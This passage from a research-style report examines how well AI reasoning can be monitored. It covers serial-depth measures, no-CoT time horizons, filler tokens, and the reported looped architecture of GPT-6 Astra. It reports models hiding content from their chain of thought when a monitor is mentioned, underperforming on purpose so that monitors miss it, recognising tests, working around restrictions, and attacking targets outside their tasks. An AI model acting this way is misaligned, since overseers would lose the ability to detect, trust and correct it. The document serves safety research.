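The result depends heavily on which nodes count as readable. To decide, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node's contents, or looking at how training shaped the node. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably readable, while vectors that training adjusted only to be useful probably aren't. The researchers acknowledge that a transformer could in principle hide an undetectable message in ordinary-looking text.

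Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the second approach into a definite rule. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the paper in November. Their measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A node counts as a readable break in the chain if it meets these conditions:

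- The model first learned to produce the node's output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The node can only produce tokens that got their meaning from that first stage of training, apart from a few special markers with a defined purpose.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

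Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not pass gradients back through the node, meaning it must not make tiny, direct adjustments to the node's output to suit the layers that use it next. The rule allows reinforcement learning, even if that makes the chain of thought unreadable in practice. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins. The rule measures only how much a model could compute without writing, so developers have to check separately whether the writing remains legible.

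The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model feeds back a weighted mixture of possible tokens at each step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because the model's first stage of training didn't include such mixtures. For 1,000 steps of reasoning, their measures of unreadable reasoning differ by a factor of about 1,000.

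Redwood and DeepMind also count gates differently. Redwood counts any function of two 32-bit values as one gate and limits the circuit to 10^26 gates. Several small operations can then merge into one gate, two 16-bit numbers fit into one value, and much of the normalisation can run alongside other work. This gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. Figures from the two methods aren't comparable, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

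### Depth in open-weight models

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, with both logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

A model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, reading about a million tokens, has a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 to the depth, doubling the vector size adds 400, and doubling the number of layers adds 8,900.

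Depth closely follows the number of layers across the open-weight models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, and no model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active weights, so a model with sixteen times as many active weights is about twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

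Latent reasoning would break this trend. With 1,000 latent thoughts, a model as small as Gemma 3 1B would have a depth of about two million, more than a hundred times that of the deepest open-weight model. Looping would increase depth by less, multiplying it by the number of loops if the whole stack repeats.

Two of the deeper models show what the measure can miss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 levels each time, which adds 12,200 levels. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the high count as a flaw in their definition. Kimi K3's recurrent layers make it deep for its number of layers. The researchers find this somewhat concerning, though less so than if the same depth came from more layers.

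### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows how much the choice of readable nodes can matter. It is a text diffusion model, which fills a block with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing one token at a time. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens.

If those vectors count as unreadable, Engels and colleagues' upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is the worst case.)

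To decide between the two, the researchers kept only the tokens in each vector to which the model gave a probability of at least 3%. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched the final text at or near the same position, or were close in meaning to it. DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's output.

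The evidence supports the lower figure for this version of the model, but some of the reasoning still disappears from the final text. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence and replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor would have to read the intermediate rounds to see that step.

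Sheffield and colleagues would still give DiffusionGemma a high depth, because it passes on vectors that never had a fixed meaning in human language. Their rule doesn't take the experiments into account, but it also can't go out of date if further training changes what the vectors contain. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning could cause such a change.

### Why Mamba adds little serial depth

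Not every recurrent layer lets a model reason at length without writing the steps down. Mamba seems able to take one more unwritten step with every token, because it passes a hidden state from each token to the next. Engels and colleagues list it among methods of latent reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks, which includes T steps across the sequence, doesn't distinguish Mamba from older designs.

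But depth depends on the function a layer computes, and a linear recurrence can be computed by a much shallower circuit than one that applies its updates in order. A parallel scan computes a million updates in twenty rounds and gives the same result, apart from rounding, as processing the tokens one by one. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba adds only logarithmic depth and DeltaNet somewhat more.

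We can estimate the size of the difference with DeepMind's gates. The next table shows the depth that one layer with states and matrices 128 entries wide adds when it processes a text of 2^20 (about a million) tokens.

| Type of layer | What it repeats | Rounds | Added depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | addition, in two separate sums | 20 for each sum | 40 |
| Mamba | multiplying and adding single entries | 20 | 40 |
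| DeltaNet | multiplying and adding matrices | 20 | 180 |
| Nonlinear recurrence | multiplying by a matrix, adding, applying tanh | 1,048,576 | about 10 million |

By this rough count, Mamba adds no more depth than attention does. DeltaNet adds more because merging two updates means multiplying two matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of 128 products. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers, and a stack of that many DeltaNet layers would have a depth of about 12,000. That is meaningfully more than attention would add, but hundreds of times less than a single nonlinear layer could add.

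This agrees with the proof by Merrill and colleagues that Mamba stays within TC0. Mamba only scales the entries of its state, so one entry can't affect another as they pass along the sequence. This rules out most forms of step-by-step reasoning inside the state.

However, a linear layer can still pose a risk despite its low depth. With negative eigenvalues, DeltaNet can follow a million swaps without writing any of them down, because a scan can merge swaps. A monitor therefore couldn't rely on the text to show where a hidden item ended up. But a linear layer can't choose each update based on the result of the previous one, as a planner does when it tries a move and uses the outcome to pick the next. For that, the model needs more layers, written tokens or a nonlinear recurrence.

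An overseer should therefore ask whether any recurrent layer is nonlinear, instead of treating all hybrids alike. One nonlinear layer is enough to make the depth grow with every token, and adding one, as Mishra and colleagues did with M2RNN, slows training only slightly. Equal depths wouldn't mean equal ability, because each step in such a chain is only a small update within one layer, whereas each step in a latent chain of thought goes through the whole model. But unlike the shared caches added to Huginn after training, the layer carries its state from token to token throughout training, so the model can learn to use it.

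## How much models can do without writing their reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits how many steps a model could take between one readable token and the next, but a trained model may use only a fraction of them. A more direct test is to make the model answer problems immediately and see how hard they have to be before it fails. *Think Fast* (June 2026) does this for frontier models. It reports a no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues describe their depth measure as a complement to this kind of testing.

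### From right and wrong answers to a time horizon

One such test uses 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from an American contest for middle-school students and from little-known Hungarian high-school contests. The model first sees ten example questions, each followed by only its answer. The tester then starts the model's reply with the word "Answer:" so that the model can't write out any reasoning first.

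The method also requires an estimate of how long each problem takes a person. Timing people on hundreds of problems is expensive, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for AIME, the American mathematics competition. These estimates are rough, but if they were all too long by the same factor, such as two, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the time it takes a horizon to double would stay the same. An error that grows with difficulty, however, would distort the trend.

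The horizon usually comes from fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the human time for a problem, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever the value of s. The fit picks the h and s that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. With a horizon of three minutes and s = 1, chosen only for illustration, the curve gives:

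| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 90% |
| 1.5 minutes | 67% |
| 3 minutes | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 9% |

A model with a three-minute horizon may therefore still solve some problems that take a person half an hour. If one success in eleven would be enough to cause harm, the horizon alone understates the risk, and an overseer also needs to know how steeply the success rate falls as problems take people longer.

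### The trend up to June 2026

*Think Fast* puts the frontier at about three minutes and estimates that the horizon doubles every 373 days. The 95% interval for that doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which leaves a great deal open:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | A three-minute horizon becomes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 167 days | 4.5 times | around the end of 2027 |
| 373 days | 2.0 times | late 2029 |
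| 691 days | 1.4 times | autumn 2032 |

The dates assume that growth continues at a steady rate from June 2026. A new architecture or a jump in pretraining could break the trend.

Human minutes are also an awkward unit, because tasks that are slow for people don't always take a model many steps. A person may need a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers on paper, while a model may have seen so much arithmetic that it needs only a few layers. *Think Fast* therefore also measures task length in reasoning tokens, the text a model writes when it is free to reason. Overseers want to know how much readable text a model can do without, and reasoning tokens come closer to measuring that. But a task's length in tokens can change over time, because a newer model may write less on the same problem.

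### Filler tokens and extra layers

*Think Fast* finds almost no gain from filler tokens, which are the blank tokens in the padding theorems. Filler tokens can help only if the model can split the work into parts and has learned to use the tokens to do those parts.

On the 907 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Dots, nonsense Latin, and several repetitions of the problem worked about as well. The gain was the same when the prompt called the extra tokens a distraction, so encouragement alone doesn't explain it.

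This gain is real but small, equivalent to making the horizon about 1.3 times as long. On the trend in *Think Fast*, the horizon would grow that much in roughly five months. The problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, where a model can work out several parts of a calculation at once, so other kinds of task may show no gain.

Filler adds almost no serial steps, so Claude must already have had enough layers to solve the additional problems it solved with filler. It needed more room or another chance to use those layers.

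Measuring the effect of layers is harder. *Think Fast* estimates it by comparing existing models, but models with more layers are usually larger in other ways too. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, is deeper than the smallest but also has 27 times as many weights. If it does better without written reasoning, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from depth. Newer models also tend to have better training data. Many developers of closed models don't publish their layer counts, so the estimate has to rely mostly on open-weight models.

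A clean estimate of the effect of depth would require models that differ only in depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained such models, but only on the cup problem, and depth may not matter as much in competition mathematics.

### Pretraining and the growth of the horizon

The best evidence on what drives the growth comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026). The study examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It also examines how they affect controllability, meaning how well a model can shape what its written reasoning shows when asked to.

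The first ability closely follows pretraining, improving as perplexity falls in the base model (the model after pretraining and before any later training). Some architectural changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

Pretraining would have this effect because ordinary text often skips steps that the model must then carry out inside its layers. Suppose a text in the training data reads "Three tickets at £17 each came to £51". The writer did the sum beforehand without showing the working, but the model has to predict the 51 in a single pass. Pretraining therefore trains the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning on long solutions puts less pressure on the model to fit its steps into one pass, because it can write them down.

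Perplexity is a blunt instrument for measuring this, however. Suppose that one token in a hundred needs some hidden calculation, and that a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 50% to 90%. The average loss falls by

0.01 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.006

which lowers perplexity by about 0.6%. A large improvement in hidden calculation can thus look like almost nothing in the average. A model could also lower its perplexity by the same amount just by learning more names and dates. The link that OpenAI found is a regularity among its models, and it might not hold for a model trained on very different data or built in a very different way.

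In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and argues that all frontier developers should publish their base models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT horizons. That would make it easier to check whether the link holds outside OpenAI. Draganover cites architectural improvements as another source of growth.

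OpenAI's own perplexity figures don't fit neatly with a steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Perplexity then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A horizon that doubles every 373 days grows more than sevenfold in three years. If the horizon depended only on perplexity, OpenAI's models should have contributed little to that growth before 2026.

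Part of the explanation may be that the figures understate progress. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If a text has a total loss of 200, the loss per token is 2.0 over 100 tokens but 2.2 over 90, although the model has predicted the text equally well. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

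Alternatively, models from other developers may account for much of the growth before 2026, or training after the base model may have taught models to make better use of what they had learned. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that growth at OpenAI could be faster from 2026 on than a trend fitted to earlier years would imply.

The role of reinforcement learning is less clear than that of pretraining. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully made monitoring harder. The later finding about controllability doesn't contradict this, because a model can get better at leaving things out on request and still write openly when nobody asks. But the model could also use that ability if something else, such as a badly designed reward,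 gave it a reason to.

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. That seems right insofar as models need to write their reasoning less as the horizon grows. It is less certain that they will actually write less, because a model that could solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning out. On such problems, a monitor depends entirely on the model continuing to do so.

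### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its results support the same conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In May, the institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, it had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

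The institute used mathematics problems to measure what models can do without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before it got beyond about six minutes.

Those six minutes and the three minutes in *Think Fast* aren't on the same scale. The six minutes are for a strong competitor, and the same work could take most people much longer. The institute's figures also cover only mathematics, and both human times are estimates. Even so, by both measurements, most models up to mid-2026 could do minutes rather than hours of human work without writing their reasoning.

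The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. It also found that monitors given only the models' actions caught recent models less often than earlier ones.

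Long reasoning therefore still helps overseers, because hard tasks require it and models struggle to control all of it. The institute similarly concludes that monitoring is useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Korbak and colleagues also based their 2025 argument on this case. The amount of reasoning that counts as a lot has since grown, and the institute sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

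Models may also recognise the tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. If a model holds back because it suspects a test, its measured horizon will be too short. A high score is stronger evidence, because a model can't answer hard problems correctly without being able to solve them, unless it has seen them before.

### Growth without more depth

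Depth has grown much more slowly than the horizon. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double every three to four years if training computation keeps growing at its present rate. Over three and a half years, a horizon that doubles every 373 days grows about elevenfold. Even at the slow end of the interval, with a doubling time of 691 days, it grows 3.6-fold. Most of the horizon's growth must therefore come from how models use their layers.

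Some of what models can do without writing their reasoning comes from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 gets 80% to 90% of past problems from well-known American competitions right without written reasoning, and does about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. On the more obscure set, where it scored 45%, it did worse on harder problems. The most likely explanation is that it has memorised answers to the famous problems. A tester who used those problems would measure a long horizon that had little to do with reasoning.

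Memory can also shorten a calculation the model has never seen as a whole. Adding the odd numbers from 1 to 99 one by one takes 49 additions, but someone who knows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² only needs to count them and work out 50². There are ten ways to swap two of five cups, so there are 10,000 possible sequences of four swaps. A layer that has memorised the result of every sequence can similarly combine four swaps in one round, instead of the two rounds needed to merge neighbouring pairs. Each fact or formula a model learns in pretraining can save steps this way, which may be one reason the horizon follows perplexity.

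Parallel shortcuts save even more. When a list of numbers doubles in length, a person takes about twice as long to add it up, but a model that adds in pairs needs only one more round. On the cup problem, Merrill and Sabharwal measured about five extra layers per doubling. At that rate, a 100-layer model would have to be only 5% deeper to handle a problem twice as long. If a task can be split up like this, the time a person needs for it can grow exponentially with the model's depth.

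Models can also make better use of their existing layers. Suppose a question requires two facts, and the model needs the first to look up the second. If it finds the first fact at layer 50 of 60, but the second is stored around layer 20, it finds the first too late to use it. Further training might let the model answer without more layers, by moving the first lookup to layer 10 or storing another copy of the second fact after layer 50. Yarden and colleagues traced a related problem in Mamba-2, which recognizes the right phone-book entry late.

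Finally, many tasks are too short to reach the limit. A three-minute competition problem might involve fifteen steps that each depend on the one before. A model with 90 layers has six layers for each step, so if it fails, it didn't necessarily run out of depth. Trained models often use very little of what their architecture allows, as Olmo 3's failure on short swap problems showed. Better training can narrow that gap for years without any change in architecture.

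These explanations have different consequences for oversight. Memorised competition answers won't help a model plan for a new situation. Parallel shortcuts might help it check many options at once, but they don't help it work through steps that each depend on the result of the last. Better use of layers could help with both.

One way to tell them apart is to compare a model's results on tasks that take people equally long but differ in how much of the work must be done in sequence. A model can add up a list of numbers in a few rounds, but it probably can't fill in the long spreadsheet of true-or-false cells that way. If a new model improves only on the first kind of task, it has probably learned more shortcuts. If it also improves on new examples of the second kind, it is doing more steps in sequence before it writes anything, which weakens the case for relying on its chain of thought.

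## GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model reported to use looping

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to the report, the technique improves Astra's performance but leaves less of the model's reasoning visible in text.

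### The report and the reply

The story came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, and some of the strongest reactions were conditional on it being true. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

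Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Adler and gives an example of why readable chains of thought matter. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected that if a leading company used looping, others would follow and use more of it.

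Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph (the longest chain of dependent steps) in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 (2023) could do little without writing out its reasoning, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to do so for hard problems. He added that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

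### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed the limit on depth, but it has not publicly described Astra as looped. Pachocki didn't deny in his post that the model is looped, and when Hashim asked for details, the company referred him back to the post. Kahn writes that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would be confirmation, but Kahn's quotes from Pachocki don't mention looping.

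The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the architecture. The number of layers, the number of loops and how the model stores its keys and values remain unknown.

The limit on depth is loose. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but suppose it was 100. Astra could then have 200 layers that run once, 100 that run twice or 50 that run four times. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. If Sol is half as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol without contradicting him.

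### An estimate with ten imaginary tests

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same team as *Think Fast*, tested Astra in the week of its release. Astra has no public setting that turns reasoning off, so the team instructed it to give the final answer immediately and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. They estimated a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 minutes. In June, the team had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

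The range is wide because the fit needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, and the suite contains few long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, but the data gave no meaningful upper limit.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The next table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The estimates are medians from repeatedly resampling the data, which is why the first estimate is higher than 2.5 hours.

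| Imaginary benchmarks added | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1, at 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| 10, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| 20, from 1 hour upwards | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

The guess that Astra would fail very long tasks is reasonable. It solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles in the suite, and these take people minutes, so it would presumably fail much longer versions. But nobody has tested this, and the researchers concede that the number they added is a judgement call. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes Astra's best results.

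The 80% horizon, the task length at which Astra succeeds four times out of five, is much steadier because the suite has plenty of tasks of about that length. It is 60 seconds with the real short-answer tests alone and 1.5 minutes with the ten imaginary ones added. It is the better number for judging what Astra can do reliably without writing.

The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result on mathematics, 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI published in the system card. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

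### Lookups, puzzles and filler

The size of the improvement varies greatly between tasks. These are some of the accuracies without written reasoning in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
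| Computing a hash | 4% | 20% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

In the lookup test, each answer is the key for the next lookup, and Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Following ten links doesn't require ten sequential steps. Sanford and colleagues proved that a shortcut is possible for such chains, and with it ten links take about four rounds. Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't show how it followed the chains, or that it needed more depth than GPT-5.5.

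Filler tokens now help as well, at least in mathematics. The researchers added counting numbers after each competition problem and measured the change from Astra's baseline of 77.1%:

| Filler tokens | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

Astra made fewer than half as many mistakes with 500 filler tokens as without them. Claude Opus 4.5 had gained 6 points on this kind of problem, and *Think Fast* had found almost no gain in earlier models. But the effect isn't general. It was at most 4.5 points on the hash task, and ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points on a test of strategic choices.

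This experiment is poor evidence that the filler gives Astra a hidden chain of computation, passed from token to token through a cache that its loops share. The filler was part of the prompt, and the long chains that cache sharing allows normally arise only while the model generates text. The gain also stopped growing after 500 tokens, as one would expect if the filler gave the model more room to work in parallel. To test for a shared cache, an evaluator would have to use problems that the model can solve only one step at a time and make it write the filler itself.

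### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench, a small public benchmark from an independent tester, tries to measure such step-by-step work directly. Each problem gives starting values for some variables and a random list of updates, and asks for one final value. This is a short version, where // means dividing and rounding down:

```
a = 6, b = 4
a = a + b
b = a - 3
a = a // b
What is the final value of a?
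```

The answer is 1. The benchmark lengthens the list until a model answering without written reasoning is right only half the time. At first, Astra handled lists about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could handle and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could.

The author then noticed that on some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. In the last line above, for example, dividing 10, 11, 12 or 13 by 7 and rounding down always gives 1, so an approximate value of a is enough. To prevent such shortcuts, the author made two new versions whose operations don't push results towards a few likely values. One contains only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. Every model did worse on the new versions, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as the next best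 model did. The comparison covers only OpenAI models.

The author finds this odd, given a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If Astra made the updates one at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each, a list three times as long would need three times the depth. But the version with swaps is the shell game, and a transformer can merge swaps. By the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to trained transformers, tripling the length takes 4.8 × log2(3), or about eight, more layers. Astra could have those extra layers without any looping, or it could have learned to merge updates better with the layers it has. The benchmark therefore shows a real jump in ability, but it can't show that the architecture changed. It can't test for cache sharing either, since all the updates are in the prompt.

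### Monitorability and alignment in the system card

OpenAI reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference arises because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing at all. On longer chains of thought, most of the gap disappears, though Astra was still harder to monitor on two of the tests.

Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning when told to. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, when the tester told it not to think about the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

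In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to do something forbidden and checked whether monitors noticed. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught every case. When the prompt did mention the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some cases. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did far better at catching sabotage. They did badly when Astra underperformed on purpose, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch this reliably. Measurements of Astra's horizon or its dangerous knowledge therefore depend on the model trying.

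Astra's alignment results were also better than Sol's. When Astra ran into a restriction during a task, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Sol attacked a set of planted services in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

The last comparison has a weakness that the other two don't, because OpenAI found those cases by judging the model's chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. Some of the drop in flags could be because Astra is harder to read rather than because it behaves better. In this simulation, Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much of this that it declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. In simulated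 hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra still attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 with an explicit ban.

### Is the architecture to blame?

On the institute's mathematics test, the horizon grew more than eightfold between two successive OpenAI models, far faster than the yearly doubling in *Think Fast*. Something other than the usual trend seems to have contributed. The reported change of architecture is an obvious candidate, because OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

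Doubling a model's depth could also lengthen its horizon by much more than a factor of two. *Think Fast* estimated from open-weight models that a horizon twice as long goes with 1.3 times as many layers. On that estimate, doubling the depth multiplies the horizon by about six, which would turn GPT-5.5's 3 minutes into 19. That matches the estimate for Astra, but the match may be a coincidence. *Think Fast* reports low confidence in the 1.3 figure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, if at all. Repeating a layer also probably helps less than adding a new one, as Schwethelm and colleagues found when they measured how well looped models predict text. Still, the calculation shows that Pachocki's limit is too loose to rule out the architecture as a cause of Astra's longer horizon.

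In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why monitoring is weakening, none of which involves looping. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate them from the reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write nothing.

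The pretraining explanation has the best evidence, which is the link between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. Looping by itself hides no more than ordinary depth does, since running 50 layers twice gives as many hidden steps as running 100 layers once. If Pachocki is right, the outlook for monitoring is worse, because developers could not solve the problem by avoiding loops.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. In the system card, OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the change in controllability, but it doesn't say the same about the longer horizon. The card also reports that the two abilities rise together. A plausible reason is that a model that can answer a question without writing out its reasoning can fill that space with unrelated text. If looping lengthened the horizon, it may have raised controllability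 indirectly, and OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would rule this out.

Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, reported that it fell with training after pretraining. Neither more depth nor better pretraining obviously explains this reversal. Something in the reinforcement learning may have accidentally rewarded control over the chain of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it didn't grade the chain of thought directly to any significant extent, which leaves indirect pressure of the kind Pachocki describes.

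There is no public evidence that Astra's loops share a cache. The system card contains some evidence against long hidden chains. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw all its writing and actions always noticed. If Astra could carry out thousands of steps through its cache, it should have been able to hide this work. The test doesn't rule out such a path, because a model may have one but never have learned to use it.

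Pretraining therefore probably explains much of the long-run trend. Looping may explain some of the jump above it, but people outside the company cannot tell how much.

### Turning up the loops later

Many critics worry less about the number of loops in Astra than about how easily OpenAI could raise it. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training new layers at great cost, but the number of loops in a looped model can be a setting. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with 32 loops on average and could run it with 64. A company under pressure from a competitor could raise the number overnight, and nobody outside would see the change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

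The research so far gives some reason to doubt that using more loops would be worthwhile. Some looped models don't improve when they run more loops than they did in training. SMELT gained nothing from a third pass, and Loopie's developers settled on two. But these results come from much smaller models and mostly measure how well they predict text. A developer who cared about difficult reasoning might find that more loops are worth the extra computation, as they were for the 16-loop sudoku solver.

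### What OpenAI could disclose

In 2025, Pachocki was one of the authors of the paper by Korbak and colleagues on chain-of-thought monitoring, which asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The system card does this at length. To settle the dispute over causes, OpenAI would also have to publish some facts about the architecture:

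- The depth of Astra relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two are about equally deep, extra depth can't explain the jump between them.
- Whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole response. Only the second would rule out long chains through a shared cache. A plain statement that no loop reads what a later loop stored would do the same.
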